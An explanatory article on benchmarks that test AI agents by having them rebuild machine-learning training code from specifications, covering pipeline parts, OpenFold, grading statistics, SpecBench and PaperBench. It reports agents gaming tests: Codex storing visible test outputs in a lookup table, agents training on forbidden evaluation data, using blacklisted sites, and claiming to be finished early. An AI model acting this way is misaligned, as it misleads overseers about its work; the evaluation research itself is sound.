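# Rebuilding Machine-Learning Training Code from a Specification as a Test of AI Systems

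## What it means to rebuild a training pipeline

Researchers test AI systems by asking them to rebuild machine-learning training code from a specification, which describes a model or an experiment and may be a research paper, pseudocode, documentation or a list of requirements. The tester withholds the original code, then checks whether the new code works by running tests on it or examining the results of the training. The new code must match the behaviour or results of a reference implementation, which is the original code or some other trusted version. Most of the systems tested are agents, which are language models that can run commands, edit files and work through many steps on their own.

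The agent has to write a training pipeline, which is all the code that turns data into a trained model. A mistake in almost any of its many parts can spoil the result without producing an error message. The code runs and the training loss falls, but the model ends up worse than it should be.

### The parts of a pipeline

A small language model in the style of GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, is a convenient example. The 124-million-parameter version has 12 layers, 12 attention heads and 768 channels, and a public reproduction takes about four days on eight A100 GPUs, according to the notes in *REPO · NANOGPT*. Universities assign a smaller version as coursework. Stanford has students write the tokeniser, model and optimiser and then train a minimal language model. NYU's *Building LLM Reasoners Assignment 1* (2026), adapted from the Stanford exercise, bars students from using nearly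 all the ready-made layers and optimisers in PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library, and supplies tests that their code must pass. The NYU model has some components newer than GPT-2's, but the pipeline has the same parts.

Rebuilding a training pipeline starts with data. OpenAI kept GPT-2's training text private, so people who rebuild the model use an open imitation of it. The NYU students use TinyStories, a collection of about two million very simple stories. The code then joins the documents into one long sequence, with a marker between them.

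The tokeniser converts this text into integers. GPT-2's method, byte-pair encoding, begins with 256 vocabulary entries, one for each possible byte. It finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary is large enough. NYU's assignment gives an example text in which "low", "lower", "widest" and "newest" occur 5, 2, 3 and 6 times. The pairs "es" and "st" both occur nine times, and the assignment breaks ties by taking the pair that sorts later, so "st" is merged first. After six merges, "newest" consists of two tokens, "ne" and "west". Breaking the tie the other way would produce a different vocabulary and fail any test that compares vocabularies, though a model that used this tokeniser might be just as good.

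The model takes a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for every possible next token. An embedding table replaces each token's integer ID with a vector, and a stack of Transformer blocks processes the vectors. Each block contains an attention layer, which lets a position use information from other positions, and a feed-forward layer, which transforms each position separately. Attention computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V are matrices of queries, keys and values that the layer derives from the vectors, d is the length of one key, and softmax turns scores into weights that sum to one. A mask hides all later positions so that the model cannot use a token to predict that same token. Without the mask, the code still runs, but the training loss is misleadingly low because the model copies the next token from its input.

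The loss is the number that training reduces. For a language model it is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over all positions, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. An untrained model assigns roughly equal probability to each token, so its loss should start near ln 50,257, or about 10.8. An initial loss far from that value suggests a bug.

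The optimiser adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss. AdamW, a common choice, keeps two running averages for each parameter: m, of the gradient g (how steeply the loss changes with that parameter), and v, of the gradient's square. At step t it makes these updates:

- m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
- θ ← θ − αₜ · m / (√v + ε), with αₜ = α√(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (1 − β₁ᵗ)
- θ ← θ − αλθ

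The learning rate α sets the size of the steps, λ pulls the parameters towards zero, ε prevents division by very small numbers, and αₜ corrects for both averages starting at zero. NYU notes that β₂ is typically 0.999 but often 0.95 for large language models, so a paper that mentions only "AdamW" leaves the value of β₂ open. Most pipelines also vary the learning rate over the run, with a short warm-up and a slow decline, and scale down any gradient that exceeds a set size.

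The training loop runs these components in order. It draws a batch of sequences, pairs each with the same sequence shifted by one token, runs the model, computes the loss and gradients, updates the parameters with the optimiser, and repeats. It also saves checkpoints periodically so that an interrupted run can resume. A complete checkpoint holds the parameters, the optimiser's running averages and the step number. If the programmer saves only the parameters, the run will resume without an error but train differently from an uninterrupted run.

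Evaluation measures the loss on text not used in training. NYU also recommends a quick check before any long run: train repeatedly on a single batch, which should bring the loss close to zero if the code is correct. Its full exercise, which trains a model of about 17 million parameters on about 328 million tokens of text, takes 30 to 40 minutes on one H100 GPU. Chat models need more stages. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) covers tokenisation, pre-training, mid-training, supervised fine-tuning and evaluation on standard benchmarks such as GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

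### Rerunning, rebuilding, repairing and improving

Papers use "reproduce" for tasks of very different difficulty, so plainer verbs are clearer. *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025) uses the word only for running existing code and calls writing the code from scratch "replication". *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), in which agents re-create known speed-ups in GPT-2 training, counts reimplementation from a description as reproducibility.

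Rerunning an experiment means executing the authors' code and checking that it gives the reported results. The agent has to install the right versions of libraries, find the data, and work out which script produces which number. This tests skill with software environments and documentation, but it requires little understanding of the method because the authors have already implemented it.

Rebuilding a training pipeline means writing its code from scratch, using the specification. The agent must understand the method well enough to program it, notice what the description leaves out, and fill the gaps sensibly. *MindForge* (2026), which concerns the rebuilding of ordinary programs, lists what starting from nothing adds: inferring the complete specification, designing an architecture with no existing code to extend, finding one's own bugs, and writing the tests that expose them. In *RECLAIM*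 (2026), a benchmark on the claims of machine-learning papers, agents succeeded considerably less often when no code was available. *From Reproduction to Replication* creates cases between rerunning and rebuilding by removing key functions from a working codebase.

A repair task gives the agent a codebase and asks for one specific change. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes the usual format, which SWE-bench made familiar: a real repository frozen at one version, hidden tests that fail before the change and pass after it, and further tests that must pass both before and after. The agent must find the right place in other people's code and change it without breaking anything else, but someone else has already made the large design decisions. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this, arguing that existing benchmarks cover narrow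 jobs such as fixing one bug or adding one feature, while people now ask agents for whole projects.

Improving a method differs from rebuilding one, but the two are easy to confuse because the agent may write an entire pipeline in either case. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent a base language model, a target benchmark, one H100 GPU and ten hours to raise the model's score by further training, but no starter code. In one task of *Singularity-Bench* (2026), the agent designs and trains a language model from scratch within 12 hours on four GB300 GPUs, choosing the architecture, size and optimiser itself. Neither task includes a description of the right pipeline or a result to match, so success depends on the agent's judgement about what to try.

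Evidence from post-training suggests that building and choosing are separate abilities. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) analyses 1,338 agent runs, in which agents reliably completed the whole pipeline, from preparing data to submitting a checkpoint, and beat the base model on every benchmark. It concludes that there is limited room for gains from better execution and that the main constraint lies elsewhere. The same material can be used to test both rebuilding and improving. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tests rebuilding by giving agents hints that describe a known speed-up, and it tests improving by withholding the hints.

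### A human precedent: OpenFold

Human researchers have rebuilt a training pipeline at full scale for AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins. DeepMind released the trained weights and the code for making predictions, but not the training code or the data needed to run it. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) supplied the missing parts and retrained the model. The paper has 34 authors, and training took about 50,000 GPU hours on 44 A100s, or about seven weeks of continuous running.

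The AlphaFold 2 paper and its supplement described the training schedule, the settings and the random alterations of the data, and the released prediction code showed how the model worked. According to OpenFold's README, the OpenFold team followed the code where it disagreed with the paper. Writing the model definition was therefore closer to translating it from Google's JAX library into PyTorch, while the training code was a true rebuild.

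AlphaFold 2 learns from alignments of related protein sequences, and DeepMind had not published its collection, so the team had to assemble a substitute early on. Part of the training set consists of proteins without a measured structure and uses an earlier model's predictions instead. The team started from the same database as DeepMind, but its filters left 270,262 alignments, while DeepMind had reported 355,993. Ahdritz and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the first filtering step, which the AlphaFold 2 paper describes somewhat ambiguously. *OpenProteinSet* reports that the team made the predictions with DeepMind's own weights because training an extra model would have cost too much. This makes the rebuild less independent of the original than "from scratch" suggests.

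The team also ran into problems that a paper would not normally describe. A preliminary version that copied the structure of the JAX code often ran out of memory with as little as 40% of it allocated, and the team had to write its own GPU routines. Some training runs also stalled at an accuracy of 0.30 to 0.35, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the experimental structure, while normal runs climbed quickly to about 0.83. Ahdritz and colleagues could not determine whether the fault was in their code or in AlphaFold 2 itself, but they fixed it by changing how the main loss was capped. The original procedure selects 90% of batches and caps the loss for every protein in them. When the team instead capped it for about 90% of the proteins within each batch, all 15 of their runs converged rapidly.

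The team checked the model code by running components of AlphaFold and OpenFold side by side. For most modules, they aimed for outputs that differed by at most 0.0001 at any point. DeepMind's weights also work in OpenFold, and OpenFold's weights work in AlphaFold. This is strong evidence that the architectures match, but only a training run could test the training code. On 90 protein domains from CASP15, a structure-prediction competition, OpenFold averaged 73.8 points out of 100 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6. The gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in either average. OpenFold did at least as well as AlphaFold 2 on exactly half of the domains.

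Bugs survived all of this. During the first and longest phase of training, a fault in the data loader removed the templates, an extra input made from known structures, for every protein without a measured structure, so only about a quarter of the training samples had them. The team also limited gradients per batch, whereas AlphaFold 2 limits them per protein, and a different group was the first to notice. Neither mistake was apparent from the overall scores, though OpenFold does worse than AlphaFold 2 on some tasks that rely on templates. A rebuild can match the headline result and still depart from the specification, which is important when designing tests.

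### Why researchers want such a test

Rebuilding tasks are appealing partly because a grader can score the agent's attempt against an answer that already exists, either the published result or the reference implementation's output, without deciding whether a new idea is any good.

The task also resembles the daily work of research engineers. *RECLAIM* points out that agents already do a growing share of the engineering behind machine-learning research. Anthropic and OpenAI say their researchers now give agents more and more of their experiments to run, but still decide for themselves which results to believe. Reliable rebuilding would also have direct value for the field. *RECLAIM* cites one long human effort that reproduced only 162 of 255 papers without the authors' code. Other studies blame such failures on missing code, missing data and descriptions that lack detail.

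Another reason to test reimplementation is that it could give early warning of AI systems that can do original research. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* treats reimplementation from a description as a necessary but not sufficient skill for automated discovery, and suggests that its task can help people monitor AI systems for recursive self-improvement, in which the systems do the research that makes them better. If automated research requires this skill, scores could rise before agents produce original results, although researchers dispute how much a high score would show.

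## How rebuilt training code can be specified and tested

The designer of a rebuilding test must decide how much the specification reveals, what code the agent starts with, what it may not use, how much time and computing power it gets, and how to score the result. These choices affect one another. For example, a terse specification rules out some of the most precise tests, because a grader cannot fairly require a detail that the agent had no way of knowing.

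It is hard to find an explicit published proposal for this exact exercise, with the original training code withheld and tests that run from single layers up to a finished model. The nearest design is *T2J-BENCH* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where agents can read and run the original training code, so they translate it from PyTorch to JAX instead of rebuilding it. Its grading could still be used here almost unchanged, because nearly all of it compares what the two versions do when they run.

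### The terms of the task

A specification can range from pseudocode to the prose of a paper, and *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* provides hints in both forms. Implementing pseudocode is closer to careful transcription, whereas an agent working from prose has to work out the details it omits. The tests must match the specification's level of detail. If the specification doesn't give AdamW's β₂, a test that compares single optimiser steps will fail agents that guess a different value from the reference code. A test of the final loss is still fair if any sensible value of β₂ can reach the required loss.

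Making a specification match its hidden tests takes work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a benchmark made from the change histories of real repositories, a language model wrote each specification from the hidden tests. Two models then attempted every specification blind, and between them solved 78% of those in the released set. The benchmark's developers checked the unsolved tasks for behaviour that the tests required but the text omitted, then either rewrote the text or kept the task as hard but fair. Models from three families also had to accept the same wording. Training code probably needs such an audit more than most software, because so much of it consists of default values that nobody thinks to write down.

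The agent may start with an empty folder, or with stubs, which are functions that have names and arguments but no contents. Yang and colleagues' *ProgramBench* prescribes no structure and tests only the finished program's external behavior. That would make training code hard to grade, because comparing gradients requires knowing which function returns them and which parameter is which. Feng and colleagues therefore require the new code to mirror the original's files and interface, which gives the agent more to get wrong. When Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, attempted their 63 tasks, about 29 attempts arranged the model's parameters differently from the reference, and fewer than two had a wrong gradient as a root cause. Some of the 29 may be bookkeeping errors that reveal little about whether the agent understood the method, and stubs would prevent many of them.

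Hiding the original code usually means cutting off internet access. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026), which covers 153 runs by agents trying to speed up GPT-2 training, agents could access only their own folder, the data, the Python environment and the language model running them. Feng and colleagues leave the network on while the agent works, but grade the code offline on a system without PyTorch, so code that secretly imports PyTorch crashes. *PostTrainBench*, as described in Import AI's newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026), also forbids agents from training on the benchmark's test data, altering the evaluation code or submitting a different model. None of these restrictions can remove what a model memorized during its own training. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem for MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild ordinary programs. It could also affect tests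 that use GPT-2, because public rewrites of GPT-2 are plentiful.

Feng and colleagues allow three hours per task on one H100, which is workable because their 45 training tasks are light fine-tuning jobs that adjust less than 1% of a model's parameters, with source code of about 4,000 lines. If the time limit is too short for one full training run, the agent submits code that it has never run to the end. Submitted code that takes more than about twice as long to run as the original scores zero on the checks that need a whole run, because Feng and colleagues consider a port that slow unusable. A benchmark meant to measure understanding of a method would be more informative if it reported speed separately.

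Scores can be all-or-nothing, or partial, as with the rubrics of PaperBench. Feng and colleagues compute

R = s_spec × (0.5 s_num + 0.5 s_beh),

where s_spec is the share of structural checks passed, s_num is the average similarity to the reference on single passes through the model, and s_beh is the average similarity over longer runs. Code that depends on PyTorch gets zero however good its numbers are. Among twenty standard pairings of an agent's scaffold with a language model, the best was OpenCode with Claude Opus 5, which averaged 0.747 on the training tasks. The benchmark's own reference port scored 0.973. The same pairing reached 0.81 on supervised fine-tuning but only 0.60 on PPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model generates its own training data.

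### Tests that need little or no training

The least demanding useful test is to load the reference's weights into the new model, feed the same batch to both, and compare the outputs, the loss and the gradients. Feng and colleagues compare each module first, then the whole model, and then repeat the whole-model comparison on inputs of other lengths and with padding. Differences in the outputs reveal a missing mask, a wrong scaling factor in the attention layer or a normalisation step in the wrong place.

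Comparing gradients can reveal some faults that comparing outputs cannot. GPT-2, for example, uses a single matrix both to embed tokens and to compute its final scores. If an agent's code uses two separate copies with the same initial values, its outputs will match the reference exactly at first. However, the reference adds the gradients from the matrix's two uses, while the agent's code keeps them separate, so the copies would diverge during training. This kind of comparison cannot detect faults in anything the grader supplies or switches off: the initial weights, the tokeniser, the order of the data, and dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training.

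A test of the optimiser gives both implementations the same weights and gradients and compares the weights after one update. It catches weight decay applied to the wrong parameters, or a missing correction for running averages that start at zero. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, leaving out that correction makes the first step less than half the correct size.

Testing only the first step can't detect a wrong β₁ or β₂, because when m and v start at zero, the AdamW update reduces to roughly αg/|g| plus the weight decay, whatever the values of β₁ and β₂. The grader can avoid this by starting from values of m and v saved in the middle of a reference run, or by comparing several steps with different gradients. Even then, the test misses errors in the learning-rate schedule, which the grader can check separately by printing α for every step. It also misses errors in gradient clipping unless the test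 gradient is large enough to trigger clipping.

Some checks need no reference implementation. One is the initial loss, which for GPT-2 should be near 10.82. A much higher value suggests that the initial weights are too large or that the code sums the loss over positions instead of averaging it. A value close to 10.82 rules out few bugs, because an untrained network predicts every target equally badly. A model with no causal mask, or with targets off by one position, also starts near 10.82.

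The single-batch check that NYU recommends shows whether the code can learn at all. Failure to memorise the batch is strong evidence of a bug, such as gradients that never reach the parameters or updates with the wrong sign. Passing is only weak evidence that the code is correct, because a network can memorise wrong targets about as easily as right ones. The model with shifted targets passes again, and the model without a mask may pass even faster than a correct one.

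The grader can catch a missing mask without a reference by changing the last token of a sequence and checking that the outputs at all earlier positions stay the same. *Singularity-Bench* leaves the architecture open, so it has no reference output to compare against. It tests whether the trained model can write the final words of 500 private passages from LAMBADA, a collection of texts made for testing word prediction. A model trained without a mask reaches a low loss by copying the next token from its input, but it can't do this when generating text, so its completions are poor.

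Testing checkpoints takes a few hundred steps of training. The grader trains for, say, 200 steps without stopping, then repeats the run but stops at step 100, reloads the checkpoint and continues. If the two runs' losses diverge after the restart, the code has probably lost the optimiser's averages, restarted the learning-rate schedule or gone back to the beginning of the data. On one machine with deterministic settings, the losses can match to the last digit.

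The grader can also split the same total batch over a different number of GPUs, which should leave the loss almost unchanged. This catches a data loader that sends identical sequences to every GPU. Another common error is to sum the gradients from all GPUs instead of averaging them. With AdamW, the loss curve still looks normal because m and √v grow by the same factor, so their ratio barely changes. Comparing the gradients directly would reveal the error. The checkpoint and GPU tests both compare the new code with itself, so they miss errors that affect every run in the same way.

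Comparisons across GPUs also need a tolerance, since rounding errors differ when the machines add numbers in a different order. *TTrace* (2025) matches each intermediate array in a multi-GPU run with its counterpart in a reference implementation, and uses a theoretical analysis of rounding to set the threshold above which a difference counts as a bug. It detected 11 known silent bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's widely used library for training large models. Benchmark designers should therefore be cautious about the reference implementation too, because an agent that follows the specification correctly will fail to match a reference that has a silent bug.

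A full training run tests everything together, including the data, the schedule and the thousands of updates that short tests never reach. It is also the least precise test, because a wrong final loss doesn't show where the fault is, and code with errors can still reach the right loss, as OpenFold's missing templates showed. It makes sense to run the short tests first and do a full run only on code that passes them.

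### Why two correct runs end at different losses

A full run starts from random weights and draws its data in random order, so two runs of the same correct code end at slightly different losses. This variation is called seed noise. Fixing the random seed does not remove all of it. Computers round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and a GPU does not always add in the same order. These small differences change the weights, which changes the next gradient, and the runs diverge.

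Prime Intellect faced both kinds of noise. Its agents tried to train a 124-million-parameter GPT model to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. To claim a record, an agent had to run its recipe eight times, on seeds it could not change, and reach an average loss below 3.27859. Prime Intellect chose that margin so that luck alone would produce a passing result about one time in a thousand. If the losses are normally distributed, the rule implies a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.0013.

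Prime Intellect gave the agents an estimate of seed noise that was slightly too high, but in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise anyway. Because GPUs are not deterministic, the same recipe on the same seed gives a different loss each time. The instructions deliberately left this out, but in 42 runs the agent also discovered it. This variation is much smaller than seed noise, so an agent that knows about it can compare two recipes on a shared seed and detect differences that would otherwise take many more runs to detect.

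Sharing a seed is harder with rebuilt code because separately written programs draw random numbers in different orders, so the same seed gives them different starting weights. The grader would have to give both programs the same starting weights and batch order, and even then the runs would gradually diverge.

Demanding exact agreement would therefore reject good code. The reference port by Feng and colleagues, written as a known-good solution, passed every check strictly on only 34 of the 45 training tasks. Feng and colleagues therefore rerun the PyTorch original several times to measure how much its final loss varies. A port whose loss falls within that range gets full marks, but outside it the score falls slowly. They measure the similarity of two losses a and b as 1 − 2|a − b|/(|a| + |b|), so a loss of 3.30 where the reference has 3.28 would still score at least 0.994. In Prime Intellect's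 speedrun, the same gap is 14 times the margin for claiming a record. Such a score measures partial progress on a difficult port well, but it distinguishes poorly between correct training code and code with a small fault.

### Deciding whether two losses are close enough

A grader can compare rebuilt training code with the original using an equivalence test. The grader sets an allowed margin for the difference in average loss in advance, and accepts the new code only if the runs rule out a larger difference. Testing whether the average losses differ significantly is common but wrong for a rebuild, because a grader who does only a few noisy runs will usually find no significant difference and may take that as success.

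As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the final losses of the reference implementation and the rebuilt code both have a standard deviation of 0.002, the allowed margin is 0.005, and the rebuilt code's mean loss is 0.003 higher. With n runs of each code, the standard error of the difference is 0.002 × √(2/n). The upper 95% bound on the difference is 0.003 + t × (standard error), where t comes from Student's t-distribution with 2n − 2 degrees of freedom and allows for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from few runs. A full equivalence test also checks that the rebuilt code is not better by more than 0.005, which is clearly true here. The last column gives the compute required if each run were the four-day GPT-2 reproduction, which uses 768 A100-hours.

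| Runs of each code | Standard error | t | Upper 95% bound | Equivalence shown? | A100-hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0016 | 2.13 | 0.0065 | No | about 4,600 |
| 5 | 0.0013 | 1.86 | 0.0054 | No | about 7,700 |
| 10 | 0.0009 | 1.73 | 0.0046 | Yes | about 15,400 |

With five runs each, the rebuilt code may well be good enough, but the data do not exclude a difference above 0.005. Ten runs each are enough to exclude one. An ordinary significance test would give nearly the opposite results, finding no significant difference with three runs each and a significant one with ten. The two results with ten runs are consistent because the codes do differ, but by an amount the grader decided beforehand was too small to matter.

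Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. Twenty runs of NYU's small model would take 10 to 13 hours on one H100, which almost any research group can manage, but twenty runs of OpenFold would take about a million GPU-hours. A benchmark can avoid some of this computation by storing the results of many reference runs and reusing them for every submission. In the example above, with 20 stored reference runs, five runs of the new code bring the upper bound down to about 0.0047, which is enough. Each further submission then requires five training runs.

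A reasonable way to choose the margin, which statistics cannot supply, is to put known bugs into the reference implementation, train it, and measure how much each bug changes the loss. If omitting weight decay raises the loss by 0.004, a margin of 0.005 cannot be relied on to catch that mistake. Feng and colleagues did something similar for their tasks on serving trained models. They planted bugs in the reference solution and found that 84% of the checks reacted to at least one of them.

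### Visible and held-out tests

An agent works better if it has tests to run while it writes, but it may then write code that satisfies those tests and little else. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens in 30 programming tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. The agent gets a specification, stubs and visible tests that mostly exercise one feature at a time. Held-out tests combine the same features and add no new requirements. For a database, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a held-out test may need all three in a single query. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the difference between the pass rates on the visible and held-out tests.

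Every frontier agent tested scored close to perfect on the visible tests, regardless of its score on the held-out tests. The gap between the two scores grew with the length of the reference program, with its 90th percentile rising by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among tasks over 25,000. Length is only a rough guide to the size of the gap, with an R² of 0.21.

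In the most blatant case, the agent, OpenAI's Codex, produced a 2,900-line lookup table instead of a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in the table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent kept the lookup table because its visible score was higher.

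Deliberate cheating like this was rare. More often, the agent wrote parts that worked separately but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues say this is not deliberate, so their term "reward hacking" includes a good deal of ordinary unfinished work. Showing the agents more tests had mixed effects. When the visible tests included combinations of features, the gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points.

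Training code of a few thousand lines is at the small end of *SpecBench*'s range, where the gaps were smaller, but features that work separately can still fail together. For example, checkpointing may work on one GPU and uninterrupted training may work on eight, yet a run that stops on eight GPUs and resumes on four may skip part of the data. Held-out tests for a rebuilt pipeline should include cases like this, along with vocabulary sizes and sequence lengths that the visible tests do not use. If the specification states the reference's final loss, an agent can print that number, so the grader has to run the training and measure the loss independently.

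### Repeated attempts by the same agent

Agents also behave randomly, so two attempts at the same task can produce quite different code. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured this variation on a task that involved improving code rather than rebuilding it. Agents received working code that trains a model to predict flight delays and had to improve the model's predictions. The score was AUC, the probability that the model ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. In the main study, six pairings of a scaffold and a language model each did the task 52 times with the same data, prompt and budget.

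Scores from repeated runs of one pairing of scaffold and language model typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the average scores of all six pairings lay within 0.0095 of one another. The variation between runs came almost entirely from the agents writing different programs, since scores moved by only about 0.0002 when Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained some of the delivered programs from scratch. When two pairings with the same language model were compared using three runs each, the weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate the number of runs needed per pairing as 16 × sd²/gap², where sd is the standard deviation between runs and gap is the difference to detect. Detecting the study's widest gap between two scaffolds on the same model, 0.0053, would therefore take about 66 runs of each pairing.

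Prime Intellect found a similar spread in its speedrun. After 24 hours, two runs with the same model and scaffold were typically 54 training steps apart, compared with the 690 steps between the starting recipe and the human record. The flight-delay study covers one task and one type of model, so its exact figures will not transfer to rebuilding, where many tests are pass-or-fail. But it makes rankings based on one or two attempts per agent hard to trust.

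Picking the best of several attempts can select one that broke the rules. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on the labelled evaluation file, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Excluding them lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected such runs first and kept the best of three attempts, the median result improved by 0.0081 over a single attempt. A benchmark can reasonably report both the best valid attempt, which shows whether an agent can rebuild a pipeline at all, and the share of attempts that succeed, which shows whether anyone could rely on it to do so.

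The two kinds of noise multiply the number of training runs needed. Ten attempts by one agent, with five training runs to judge each, require 50 full runs for a single task. Those runs would take 25 to 33 hours on one H100 with NYU's small model, but about 38,000 A100-hours with the GPT-2 reproduction. This difference is a good reason to build such a benchmark around small models.

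## Rebuilding experiments from published papers: PaperBench, Replica and RECLAIM

A research paper is an obvious specification for a rebuilding test because it describes a method and reports the results that a correct rebuild should give. Working from a paper is demanding because the agent has to work out which experiments matter, find the data, and guess what the researchers did where the text is vague. Grading is also harder, because a paper may report dozens of experiments, and without a shared code structure the grader can rarely compare gradients or optimiser steps. Benchmarks based on papers therefore rely more on lists of requirements, the outcomes of the experiments, and language models that read the agent's code and logs.

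### How PaperBench works

Researchers who build such benchmarks usually compare them with PaperBench (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI released in April 2025. PaperBench uses 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) singled out as "Spotlight" or "Oral". The papers cover 12 topics, including reinforcement learning and probabilistic methods, and a human expert would need at least several days to replicate one.

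The agent gets the paper and an addendum with clarifications from the paper's authors. It must write all the code for the experiments from scratch, including a script, reproduce.sh, that runs everything. It can browse the web but can't use sites on the paper's blacklist, which covers the authors' own code and any other replication online. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for blacklisted addresses, checked the hits by hand, and scored 10 of their 646 runs as zero for breaking this rule.

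When the agent finishes, the graders copy its code to a new virtual machine with one A10 GPU and run the script there. This separates results the code produces from numbers the agent typed into a file. Scripts may run for up to 12 hours, but the agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average. Such short runs suggest that most submissions attempted only a small part of the experimental work.

Finally, a language model grades the code and its output against a rubric that the agent never sees. One of each paper's original authors helped write its rubric, which took several weeks per paper. Each rubric is a tree that starts from a broad outcome, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions, and divides it into narrower requirements. Starace and colleagues kept dividing until an expert who knew the paper could check each requirement in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these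 smallest requirements, called leaves.

### From leaf grades to a score

PaperBench has three types of leaf. For a code-development leaf, the judge reads the source code and decides whether it appears to implement a requirement correctly. An execution leaf passes if the script ran a particular experiment. A result-match leaf passes if the output shows a particular finding from the paper, which is often a pattern rather than an exact number. For example, one leaf requires the output to show that removing a certain term from a forecasting method lowers its average score in every set-up.

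Each leaf gets 1 or 0. The score of any higher node is the weighted average of the nodes directly below it,

s = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

and the score at the root is the submission's score for that paper. The weights reflect how important a requirement is to the paper, which may have little to do with how hard it is to meet.

For example, the rubric for a hypothetical paper proposing a new optimiser might have two branches, one for the main comparison with AdamW (weight 3) and one for a second experiment without learning-rate warm-up (weight 1).

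| Branch | Requirement | Type | Weight in branch | Grade | Share of final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Code implements the new update rule | Code development | 2 | 1 | 37.5% |
| Main comparison | Script trains a model with each optimiser | Execution | 1 | 1 | 18.75% |
| Main comparison | New optimiser reaches a lower loss | Result match | 1 | 0 | 18.75% |
| No warm-up | Code can switch off warm-up | Code development | 1 | 1 | 6.25% |
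| No warm-up | Script trains without warm-up | Execution | 1 | 0 | 6.25% |
| No warm-up | New optimiser still reaches a lower loss | Result match | 2 | 0 | 12.5% |

The main branch scores (2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75 and the second scores (1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25. The root therefore scores (3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25)/4 = 0.625, so the submission gets 62.5% even though it reproduced neither of the paper's findings.

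Starace and colleagues accept this deliberately. A rubric made only of result-match leaves would measure replication most directly, but agents would get almost no credit until they could do nearly everything, so scores would not reflect gradual progress. Code-development leaves alone would be enough if a reader could tell whether code is correct without running it, but that is not feasible for code this complex.

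### PaperBench scores at launch and since

For PaperBench's launch, OpenAI tested six models from an earlier generation, with three runs per paper, a 12-hour limit and one A10 GPU. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) had the highest average score at 21.0%, OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and no other model exceeded 6.0%. Every model except Claude often stopped early, claiming that it had finished or had met a problem it could not solve.

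The ranking depended heavily on the scaffold. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop early and prompted the models to work in small steps, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude fell to 16.1%. A longer time limit raised o1's score to 26.0%. The familiar figure of 21.0% is the best score only in the main set-up.

For a human baseline, OpenAI recruited eight people who held or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. They made three independent attempts at each of four papers, working only on papers they felt confident about replicating. They worked part-time over four weeks, mostly with the same type of GPU as the agents, and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After the first week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers where that attempt reached 48 hours, the participants scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%. The 48 hours include time when experiments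 ran unattended.

o1 was ahead at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about 24 hours. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, whose score is the best of three attempts, while o1's appears to be an average over repeats. Even so, o1's early plateau suggests that more time would not have closed the gap.

Starace and colleagues estimate that one 12-hour PaperBench attempt by o1 costs about $400 in model fees, plus $66 for grading. They therefore released a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, in which nobody runs the submitted code and the judge grades only the code-development leaves, so the invented submission above would score 100%. The variant requires no GPU and reduces the grading cost to about $10 per paper. o1 scored 43.4% on it, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark with the same scaffold.

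The variant and the full benchmark measure somewhat different things. Across o1's attempts, their scores had a correlation of only 0.48, so the variant's score accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score. Starace and colleagues recommend the variant only as a noisy first indication.

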